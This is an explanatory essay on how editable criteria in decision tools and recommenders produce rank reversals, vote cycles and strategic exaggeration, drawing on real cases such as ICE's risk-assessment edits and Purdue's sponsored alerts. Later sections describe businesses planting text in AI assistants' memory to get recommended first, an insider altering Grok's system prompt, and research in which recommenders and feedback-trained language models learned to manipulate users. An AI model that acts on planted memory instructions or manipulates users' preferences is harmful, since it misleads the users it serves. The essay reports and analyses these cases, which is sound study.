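Someone who recognizes their own feed but prefers another has given the platform two conflicting instructions. Similar conflicts arise between successive edits and between people who share a system. Recommendations can also shift when nobody has changed the criteria or weights.

### An option nobody would choose

Suppose the relief agency hears of a fourth shelter, D, which is 15 minutes away and costs $200,000. A is nearer and costs half as much, so the agency has no reason to choose D. But adding D to the list changes the recommendation.

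| Shelter | Time score | Cost score without D | Cost score with D | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.786 | 0.125 | 0.393 |
| D | 0.75 | – | 0 | – | 0.375 |

The weights are equal throughout. Without D, costs span $40,000, so 20 minutes count as much as $40,000 and a minute is worth $2,000. Including D widens the cost range to $140,000, which raises the value of a minute to $7,000. A costs $4,000 more than B for each minute it saves, so A loses to B without D but beats it when D is included. The weight on time above which A beats B falls from 0.667 to 0.364.

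Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, found the same effect with a more complex aggregation rule and an invented table of eight suppliers. Adding a ninth supplier that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed the order of three pairs. Removing one supplier at a time reversed two pairs in three of the eight cases and none in the other five. None of the reversals involved the top supplier. Rescaling changes the overall order of two options by stretching some criteria more than others, though it never changes their order on any single criterion.

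*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 examples reproduced from published work. Making lower-ranked options slightly worse left the top option first in 96.3 percent of them, but the changes were small, and none was as extreme as D. The study also split each problem into pairs of options and ranked every pair separately. The pairwise results contradicted one another in 14.8 percent of the examples, and rankings rebuilt from the pairs failed the consistency test in 48.1 percent. Splitting is a harsh test for systems that rescale, because when A and B are the only options, each scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, regardless of how large the differences were.

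### The dispute over rank reversal

The argument about whether rank reversal is a fault began with Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). AHP originally scaled the options' scores on each criterion to add up to 1. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding an option can then reorder the existing ones, even if the new option is nearly identical to one of them. Suppose the agency weights time and cost equally, and judges A three times as good as B on time and B four times as good as A on cost. B wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If an identical building next to B becomes available, the scores are rescaled to include it, and A then leads each of the two identical buildings by 0.356 to 0.322.

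Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total (recounted in Aires and Ferreira, 2018, *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*). B then wins by 0.667 to 0.625 with or without the copy. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, replied that this method could reverse ranks too. For example, adding a shelter twice as good as B on cost but almost worthless on time would halve B's cost score and put A ahead. Belton and Gear answered that the weights must change with the scale.

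Saaty and Vargas also argued that a new option may legitimately change the decision. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* gives the example of a woman who slightly prefers hat A to hat B. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of A, the woman buys B, because someone else in town might wear the other A. In Saaty's calculation, A leads by 0.6 to 0.4 before the copy appears, and afterwards B scores about twice as high as A. But Saaty also changes the rareness judgment from a tie to six-to-one in favour of B. Without that change, A would have stayed ahead. A system with fixed scales would reach the same result if the buyer gave A a lower score for rareness.

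In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) object that such a criterion makes each option's score depend on the other options, whereas these methods assume that options are scored independently. They are right, but the operator can at least see which score changed and why.

In another of Saaty's examples, a company prefers Jack to Susan only because he has computer skills it needs. After it hires John, who also has those skills, it prefers Susan. Hiring John changed what the company needed, but an application from him would not have. D is like an application, since listing it doesn't change the journey to A or B or the cost of either.

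The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. Saaty and colleagues recommend an "ideal" mode that scores new options against the best of the original ones and lets them score above 1, so the original options stay in the same order relative to each other. They keep the older mode for decisions in which uniqueness matters, such as choosing a hat. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* similarly argues that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but requires analysts to identify the situations the method suits.

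### Fixed scales and what they cost

Monat's remedy, fixing the ends of each scale in advance, would have prevented the switch to A. On the original scales, D scores −2.5 on cost, the other scores stay the same, and B remains the recommendation. Edalatpanah proves that fixed scales have the same effect under the more complex rule.

However, someone has to choose the ends of the scales, and Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOPSIS-RAD* that many criteria have no known limits. If a new option falls outside the scale, the operator must either discard it or redraw the scale, which can bring back rank reversal. A weighted sum avoids this choice by allowing negative scores, but some rules can't allow them. Very wide scales can make good results look mediocre. For example, if real marks run from 15 to 40, a 35 may be excellent but look mediocre on a scale from 0 to 100.

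Costa and colleagues instead ask the operator for an unacceptable level and a desired level on each criterion. Their method removes unacceptable options before scaling the rest, and gives no extra credit beyond the desired level. With a cost limit of $150,000, it would remove D before D could stretch the scale. But a similar shelter at $149,000 would pass, and if the system took its scale from the remaining options, A would still overtake B.

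The system could also keep its flexible scales and adjust the weights to match, as *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes for AHP. D makes the cost range 3.5 times as wide, so the weight on cost should rise from 0.5 to 0.78. A minute is then worth $2,000 again, and B wins by 0.89 to 0.78. Software should make this correction automatically, because people usually adjust the weights too little.

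### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose the agency compares the shelters in pairs. It prefers A to B because A is nearer, B to C because B is nearer and cheaper, and C to A because C has 60 more beds. Each preference is reasonable, but no single set of weights can produce all three, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Saaty and colleagues accept a little inconsistency as realistic. Suppose the agency prefers shelter A to B, B to C, and C to A, and calls the preferred shelter twice as good in each pair. AHP then gives all three the same score, which agrees with none of the agency's answers. The analyst would at least be able to see the problem from the consistency ratio of 0.43.

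Decision theorists use the money-pump argument to show that such a cycle is irrational. Suppose the agency has rented A and will pay $500 to exchange any shelter for one it prefers. It exchanges A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with the shelter it started with and $1,500 less.

The argument assumes that the agency acts on each preference separately, pays every time, and never notices that it is going in a circle. A system that only gives advice usually charges nothing for another request, so the agency loses time instead of money. It does lose money if the system also carries out its recommendations, for instance by cancelling one lease and signing another. Even when the advice is free, the final recommendation depends on which comparison the agency made last.

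The money pump also doesn't show which preference to give up. A system could display the three answers together and ask the agency to revise one, or to choose among all three shelters at once.

### Edits whose order matters

Two compatible edits can produce different results depending on their order. Suppose time, cost and beds start with equal weights, and the agency wants 0.6 on time and 0.3 on cost. Each time it sets one weight, the software scales the other two in proportion so that the total stays at 1.

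| Edits | Time | Cost | Beds | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 0.6, then cost to 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Cost to 0.3, then time to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.185 | 0.215 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Both together | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The second edit always undoes part of the first. An agency that sets the cost weight first gets option A, even though option B is better at the weights it requested. Software can prevent this by letting operators lock a weight, or by keeping a list of requests and satisfying them together. If the requests conflict, the software can report that, as planners that find minimal conflicts do for goals.

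Written instructions are harder to lock. In the poster example from Subramonyam and colleagues, asking for something "less childish" may also change parts the user was already happy with. A larger font, for example, may require new spacing and a new layout. Correcting the layout may then disturb something else, and the final poster depends on the sequence of corrections. Subramonyam and colleagues want systems to display a list of attributes. If the user corrected that list instead, the system could apply the same requirements to later versions, though a language model might still fail to follow all of them.

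### When people ask for one thing and do another

Many systems also learn from behaviour, which may contradict what their users ask for. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, which would probably have been right for salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

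In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. When an item tempts the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The average results of a session are

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time. The probability that the user's interest continues after each item is q, and the probability that the item tempts them into another is p. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the items they watch after they would rather have left. A user who expects a negative value does not visit.

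The table shows four feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both produce much longer sessions than the original, but one has twice the original's value and the other loses most of it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions grow until the user suddenly quits. This happens even though the platform's only goal in the model is to make its users happy.

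Tempting items may also be more valuable, so temptation is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out when behaviour is a reliable guide. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the third feed, the answer would be five items instead of nine. The platform could also check whether satisfaction falls in the longest sessions. Surveys produce too little data to rank every post, but they could show how far to trust behavioural data.

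The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and asks for less of it out of embarrassment might disagree. People also make few requests, and those requests go out of date, so a system that ignored behaviour would miss most of their new interests.

Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, argues for letting users tell a feed what they want. A person may read about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results, then lose interest when the news is good. The feed may keep returning to the illness because watch time doesn't show whether someone watched out of pleasure, fear or a wish to check the facts. Trattner argues that if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month even if they read a related article, but that a platform may adjust a "show less" request in response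 to later behaviour if it makes that clear.

This division is sensible because the user can check whether the platform keeps to a pause of stated length, while behaviour can still guide all other recommendations. If the user keeps searching for the paused topic, the platform can ask before ending the pause early.

### Several operators with different aims

A group may be inconsistent even if each operator is consistent. Suppose three members of the agency rank the shelters. The medic cares most about time, the treasurer about cost, and the housing officer about beds. The housing officer prefers A to B because ten minutes matter more to them than ten beds.

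| Member | Ranking | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Treasurer | B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Housing officer | C, A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average weights | B, A, C | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two shelters and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if they start with A against B, A wins if they start with B against C, and B wins if they start with C against A.

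The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet three conditions at once:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how the members order those two.
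- No single member's preferences always prevail.

The theorem does not rule out averaging the members' weights, because weights contain more information than rankings. On fixed scales, averaging never produces a cycle or overrules a unanimous preference, and a third option never changes the order of two others. Averaging avoids these problems by taking account of how strongly members prefer one option to another, which Arrow's second condition forbids. For example, if the treasurer's weights were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the treasurer would still rank the shelters B, C, A, but the average weights would now favour A over B by 0.50 to 0.47.

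Averaging has drawbacks that the theorem does not cover. In the table, it recommends B although two of the three members prefer A. It also assumes that the medic's 0.8 and the treasurer's 0.7 measure the same thing, which nobody can check directly. If the members submit only rankings, which a formula converts into points, Arrow's theorem applies again.

The type of average also matters. If one member calls time four times as important as cost and another calls it a quarter as important, the ordinary average makes time 2.125 times as important as cost. But averaging the reverse comparisons makes cost 2.125 times as important as time, which contradicts the first result. AHP uses the geometric mean, which makes time and cost equally important either way. Saaty and colleagues concede that the group's judgments may go against a unanimous preference when members' own judgments are inconsistent,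 but they see no objection if the members have agreed to the method.

When several people share one set of sliders, the last person to edit replaces the others' weights, which hides any disagreement between them. A better design would store each member's weights separately and show the recommendation under each set as well as under the average. The agency could then see that its members disagree about what matters, which no formula can settle for them.

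### Telling learning from error

Some inconsistency is a sign that people are learning. Cabral and colleagues cite Figueira and Roy's view that decision aids do not uncover a preexisting "true" ranking, so some instability is natural. Similarly, Saaty points out that a person who has been to only a few restaurants may change their standards after trying one more.

This justifies changes in people's preferences, but not every change in a recommendation. If the agency sees D's price and decides that $40,000 is a small difference after all, it has learned something and should change the weights itself. The same change isn't justified when the software makes it by stretching a scale, because nobody has learned anything.

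A system can show what an edit implies, even though it cannot infer an operator's reasons from a slider. If the agency raises the weight on time from 0.5 to 0.7 on the original scales, the program can report that a minute is now worth about $4,700 instead of $2,000, and that A has replaced B as the recommendation. An agency that moved the slider by mistake would probably notice. UK Government guidance includes a similar check, in which stakeholders review the scores before weighting begins.

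The system can also ask again later, preferably in a different form, such as a choice between two shelters instead of a slider. A considered answer is more likely to recur than a careless one. But repetition shows only that a preference is stable, not that the person endorses it. Someone may reach for the chips every evening and wish they didn't. For this reason, a feed might ask in the morning about what the person watched the night before.

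A history of edits helps interpret the answers. It should record each change, the options on the screen at the time, the resulting recommendation and any reason the operator gives. A single shift after new information, such as a report that two patients arrived too late, looks like learning. Weights that keep moving between 0.5 and 0.7 suggest indecision, or two people using the same account.

The distinction matters most for programs that learn weights from choices, because many of them assume that the weights never change. If the agency's older choices imply a weight of 0.5 on time and its recent ones imply 0.7, such a program may estimate 0.6, which is wrong for both periods. With a dated history, it could check whether the older choices still apply. The same history would show that nobody edited the weights between the day the system recommended B and the day it recommended A, and that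 the only new entry was shelter D.

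## Who can exploit the power to edit, and what limits it

A dated history of edits records who changed a criterion, but not who is affected by the change. If the relief agency sets the weight on time too high, it rents the wrong shelter and bears the consequences itself. In many systems, the consequences fall on someone else, such as a patient or a person under arrest. Sometimes the person making the edit has no right to make it.

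### An agency edits against the people it assesses

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer usually runs a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. The program adds up points for danger to the public and, separately, for risk of flight. It rates each total low, medium or high, then uses a table of rating combinations to determine whether to recommend detention, recommend release or leave the choice to a supervisor. The supervisor makes the final decision and must explain any departure from the recommendation.

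ICE can change the points, the boundaries between ratings and the table. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) traced ICE's edits through documents they obtained with a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit. Each new version changed the recommendation for someone with two ordinary traffic offences from the past five years, no other record and a low flight risk.

| Version | Points for the offences | Danger rating | Recommendation |
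|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 | Low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 | Medium | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 | Low | Release |
| June 2017 | Not published | Not published | Detain, or supervisor decides |

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk-assessment system could make. ICE said it did this to align its processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018). ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the system began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

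In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. The drop was sudden, so a gradual change in who was arrested is unlikely to explain it. But ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed.

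Human review did little to offset the edit. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain. Afterwards, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

The fall was steeper at ICE's New York office. Newsday reports these figures from a federal judge's order.

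| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Less than 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025, after a court settlement | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The New York release rate for people the program rated low risk fell from 47 percent to 3 percent, according to *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a summary by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued ICE over the practice. These comparisons span several years and include the effects of other policy changes, so Hausman's figures are better evidence of the software edit's effect.

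The objection is that ICE made the change inside a program that was supposed to measure risk, though ICE was entitled to edit its own program and a new government may legitimately want to detain more people. Evans and Koulish argue that the US Constitution permits this kind of detention only to prevent flight or danger, and that ICE had replaced both aims with its enforcement priorities. An officer who read "detain" on the screen could not tell whether the recommendation was based on the person's record or on a decision that applied to everyone.

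### Weights chosen to fit a decision

In January 2014, ICE made a less conspicuous edit, raising drug possession from low to moderate severity and lowering the top of the low-danger range from 4 points to 3. In a memo to field offices, ICE said the changes would bring the program closer to the "actual Detain/Release decisions" its staff were making, so supervisors would need to override it less often.

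Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on what supervisors already did, not on evidence that people rated low risk had committed new crimes after release. The changes also made supervisors' disagreement with the program harder to see. Supervisors previously had to explain why they detained someone rated low risk, but once the program rated the same person medium risk and left the choice to them, they had nothing to override or explain.

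Programs that learn weights from choices also fit their criteria to past decisions, which is reasonable when those decisions are the standard. But ICE had introduced its program partly to make detention decisions more consistent and tie them to risk, and fitting the scores to existing practice defeated that purpose.

The same thing can happen on a small scale. An official at the relief agency who has already promised the lease to shelter A could move the weight on time to 0.70, just past the flip point, and report that A came first in a formal analysis. A weight of 0.70 would not look absurd, but the official cannot justify every shelter this way. To justify C, they would have to add beds as a criterion and give it a large weight, which colleagues are more likely to question.

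An agency can guard against this by agreeing on the weights before anyone sees the scores. But sensible weights depend on how much the options differ, so an analyst can reveal the ranges, such as 10 to 30 minutes and $60,000 to $100,000, but not which shelter has which values. The agency then gives up the chance to learn from the first recommendation, unless it allows later changes and asks for a reason each time.

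### A sponsor buys a place in the criteria

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and sold drug companies "sponsorships" of the software's alerts. Sponsors could help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and, in some cases, draft its wording, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

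Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, paid about $960,000 for a simple rule-based alert about pain. The alert prompted doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient scored 4 or more at least twice within a few months, further prompts suggested a detailed questionnaire and a treatment plan. The treatment options listed with the plan included extended-release opioids, the long-acting kind that Purdue sold.

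Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that describe how its marketing staff shaped these rules. The Department of Justice alleged that a marketing executive with no expertise in treating pain proposed edits to make prescriptions more likely. Newly published national guidelines recommended trying other treatments first, but the menu listed extended-release opioids as an equal option, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Practice Fusion had earlier proposed an alert to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but Purdue did not pursue it.

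The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to it. Prosecutors did not explain in the charges how they allowed for other differences between the two groups, so their estimate is less certain than the evidence of intent in the companies' own emails.

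A doctor at Purdue raised concerns before the launch. Purdue responded by changing the planned analysis to stop measuring whether prescriptions of its drugs increased, but left the alert unchanged. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. Neither the objection nor the contract prevented the launch, because nobody independent of the sale had the power to stop it.

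In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid company, but the civil claims about 13 other sponsored alerts remained allegations. Practice Fusion also had to get an independent organization's approval before using any sponsored alert, and had to publish documents about its conduct.

### An insider changes a chatbot's instructions

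Doctors could at least see the alert on the screen, but chatbot users normally don't see the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Two days later, xAI said that an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt had instructed it to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee and reports that it bypassed the company's normal code review.

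This account comes from xAI itself. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for a similar incident in February. Staff were able to bypass the review process twice in about three months, so it was a weak barrier.

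xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reports. Publication would help outsiders notice an edit like this one, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. But users noticed the May edit within hours without seeing the prompt, because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. An instruction to favour one side only when someone asked about South Africa would probably have lasted longer.

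### Outsiders plant preferences

Many AI assistants store facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. This memory works as a set of criteria that the user builds up over time. An outsider who gets text into this memory can change the recommendations the user receives without access to the company's systems.

Microsoft (2026) found that businesses were attempting this for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 distinct texts that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The texts came from 31 real businesses, not criminal groups, in industries that included health, finance and legal services. The businesses hid the texts behind features that looked helpful.

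Once such a text is in memory, the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. A user who later asks for the best accounting software may get a recommendation that a vendor wrote weeks earlier. If the user asks why, the assistant may say that the user prefers this vendor.

The figures count only attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many memories or purchases had changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attempts no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Users of most assistants can look at their stored memories and delete any they don't recognize, but they have little reason to look unless they suspect something.

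### Exaggerated weights

Authorized users can also exploit a system by misreporting what they want. Averaging the three members' weights led the agency to shelter B, the housing officer's last choice. The housing officer prefers C and actually gives beds a weight of 0.6, but could claim to care only about beds.

| Weights reported | Average on time | Average on cost | Average on beds | Score of B | Score of C |
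|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Housing officer puts everything on beds | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Treasurer also puts everything on cost | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

By exaggerating, the housing officer changes the recommendation from their last choice, B, to their first. If the treasurer also exaggerates, B wins again, but the agency's records now misstate what two of its three members want, and anyone who later uses those weights to choose a warehouse will start from false numbers.

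Taking the median of each weight instead of the average does not solve the problem. With honest weights, the medians (rescaled to add up to 1) favour A, but if the housing officer exaggerates as before, C wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule allows at least three options to win, leaves nothing to chance, and lets people rank the options in any order, then either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise. The housing officer needed to know roughly what the others had reported, so collecting the weights privately would make exaggeration riskier.

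### Decoy options

A seller who cannot change the weights may still be able to change the list of options. Adding the expensive shelter D, which nobody would choose, moved A ahead of B because the software rescaled the costs. If A's seller can add listings, they have a reason to add D.

Removing every option that is worse than another on every criterion would eliminate D, since A is both nearer and cheaper. But the owner could instead list a shelter that is 9 minutes away and costs $200,000, which would stay on the list because it is the nearest. With equal weights and rescaled scores, A would then beat B by 0.83 to 0.74. Fixed scales prevent both tricks because adding an option doesn't change the scores of the others.

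They don't protect people who read the list themselves. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two rivals, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the rival that beats it. D has this relation to A and B. Later experiments often failed to find the effect when they used pictures or real products instead of tables of numbers, but a decision-support tool usually shows such a table.

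### Systems that change what their operators want

All these edits come from people, but a system that learns to satisfy its operator can also benefit from changing the operator's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them or because people who hold them strongly engage more. A recommender that maximizes engagement over months therefore gains by moving users toward those preferences, even if nobody designed it to.

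Suppose a user's interest is 0.6 in gardening and 0.4 in political outrage, and the engagement with each post equals the user's interest in its subject. A system that considers only the next post shows gardening and gets 0.6. A system that plans further ahead may learn that showing outrage posts for weeks raises the user's interest in them to 0.9. It then gets 0.9 per post, which counts as serving the user better by the system's own measure.

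Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the user's preferences with those they would have had under some "safe" alternative. One candidate is the way preferences would develop if the user saw randomly chosen posts. The penalty is

D = Σ E[engagement under actual preferences − engagement under safe preferences]

Both terms refer to the same posts, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over time. If the user's interests would have stayed at 0.6 for gardening and 0.4 for outrage without the system, each outrage post adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to D. A system that subtracts D from engagement then scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for an outrage post and 0.6 for a gardening post, so changing the user's interests would not raise its score.

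In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point, and one that optimized only for the next step did so to a lesser degree. By their measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 percent worse than a recommender trained with a penalty. The penalized recommender still generated engagement. However, the simulated users' preferences followed a model that the researchers had chosen, and they acknowledge that no one has yet measured the extent of such manipulation in practice.

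Later work found a similar incentive in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate easily influenced users, even when only 2 percent of users fit that description. They behaved normally with the rest, so an average satisfaction score would hardly have revealed the problem.

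The penalty discourages every departure from the safe preferences, including those that users would welcome, and this drawback matters for any system with editable criteria. For example, a person may discover a love of opera through a recommender when random posts might never have led them to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems.

### What each limit stops and what it costs

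The simplest limit is a bound on each weight. If no member of the agency could put more than 0.7 on any criterion, the housing officer could not make C win, and B would stay first. But the cap would also lower the medic's honest weight of 0.8 on time. Bounds also don't prevent edits to other parts of a system, such as when ICE removed release from its table.

A hard constraint that no operator can lift, such as a rule that release must remain a possible recommendation, would have prohibited that edit. But such a rule may achieve little by itself, as the New York office shows. A 2022 settlement required ICE to consider release in every covered case, document each assessment, train its officers and give the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data, yet the release rate stayed below 1 percent. On August 7, 2025, the judge found that the office had made no meaningful changes and ordered it to comply.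 The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that sued, say in their statement *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that the order also extended the monitoring by a day for every day of noncompliance.

The settlement constrained only the process, so an officer could fill in the form and still detain nearly everyone. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told City Limits that it was unclear what compliance would look like. A required release rate would be easier to check, but it could force ICE to release someone dangerous, or let it detain someone harmless once it had met the quota. The monitoring data were still useful, because without them the lawyers could not have shown the court that so little had changed.

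Separating authority means nobody can make certain edits alone. Practice Fusion's independent reviewer and xAI's promised code review both work this way. An agency could have one person score the shelters and another set the weights, so that neither can easily arrange a particular winner. This takes time, and it fails when the reviewer wants the same result as the editor. ICE's supervisors could have corrected the effects of the 2017 edit, but they reinforced them instead.

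Logs and disclosure don't prevent an edit, but they help other people discover and challenge it. Evans and Koulish had to sue to get ICE's scoring rules, years after the changes had affected people. Hausman concludes that policy changes made through software should be as transparent as any others. However, people can use published criteria to raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. This is a strong reason to keep a fraud detector's weights secret, but a weak one in ICE's case, because the criteria were mostly facts such as past convictions and family ties.

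A log is also useful only if it records the right things. Purdue stopped measuring the one effect that would have exposed its purpose, and ICE's 2014 edit reclassified overrides, which required an explanation, as ordinary decisions, which did not. Whoever controls the criteria should therefore not be able to decide alone what the log records.

A program can also warn people when a small edit changes a result. If the program handles thousands of cases, it could run the new criteria on last year's cases before they take effect. Such a test would have shown in January 2014 how many people with two traffic offences were about to lose a recommendation of release, and in 2017 that release recommendations were about to disappear. ICE's managers intended that result, so warning them would have been no use. The warning has to reach someone outside the group making the edit. If it appears too often,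 people will dismiss it without reading it.

Finally, someone can review the cases in which staff override the program. Frequent overrides may mean that the criteria are wrong or that staff are ignoring good advice, and the overrides alone don't show which. In 2014, ICE took them as a sign of a fault in the program. A better test would have compared the program's ratings of the people supervisors released with what those people went on to do, although nobody can observe what the detained people would have done if released. Requiring a reason for each override also favours whatever the program recommends. When it recommends detention in nine cases out of ten, nearly all the extra paperwork falls on officers who want to release someone.

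### Layered permissions for language models

Companies that build language models combine several of these limits by giving different people different powers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, assigns each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and nobody using the model can override them. OpenAI's other system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's instructions, and last a set of defaults that any higher level can change. When two instructions conflict, the one with more authority generally prevails.

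Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes similar layers of control for its Claude models. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that use Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further where the business allows. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of instructions.

The constitution relies more on the model's judgment of an unusual instruction. Claude should follow a business's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, but should give less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be. The constitution also lists protections for users that a business cannot remove. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being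 an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Judgment can handle unforeseen cases, but it is harder to predict than a strict order of authority. A model can also misjudge a legitimate instruction, and a dishonest business can invent a plausible reason for a harmful one.

Neither document would have settled all four cases. Under both, text that the model finds on a website is information, not an instruction it must obey. The planted preferences that Microsoft found got around this distinction because they looked like the user's own requests. Someone inside xAI made the unauthorized edit to Grok, above the level at which developers and users can intervene. An edit can also affect people who aren't users, such as a patient whose doctor consults a model or an immigrant whom an officer assesses with one. These people give the model no instructions, so the order of authority doesn't include them, and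 general rules against causing harm have to protect them.

These permissions also differ from those of ordinary software. A planning program can reject any weight above 0.7, but a language model has to recognize that an instruction exceeds someone's authority and then act on that judgment. A company that needs a firm limit should enforce it in the surrounding software where it can, such as by asking the user to confirm each new memory before the assistant stores it.

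### When a limit blocks a correction

Every limit on editing also makes existing mistakes harder to correct. If a court had frozen ICE's criteria after the harsh edit of January 2014, two traffic offences would still have counted as a medium danger. The edit of February 2015 set their points to zero, which was fairer to people who could not get a driving licence because of their immigration status. But the same edit gave 14 points for flight risk to anyone who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014. Nine points were enough for a high rating, and community ties could subtract at most six. The 2014 edit was mixed too, since it gave more credit for family ties and halved the points for petty theft.

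A reviewer who had to accept or reject each package as a whole would have blocked good changes or let bad ones through. Reviewing each change separately takes longer, but it avoids that choice and lets the reviewer ask what evidence supports each change. Records of missed court appearances are relevant to a flight-risk score, but a new enforcement priority is not. A government that wants a new priority can announce it as policy and defend it openly, without changing the score.

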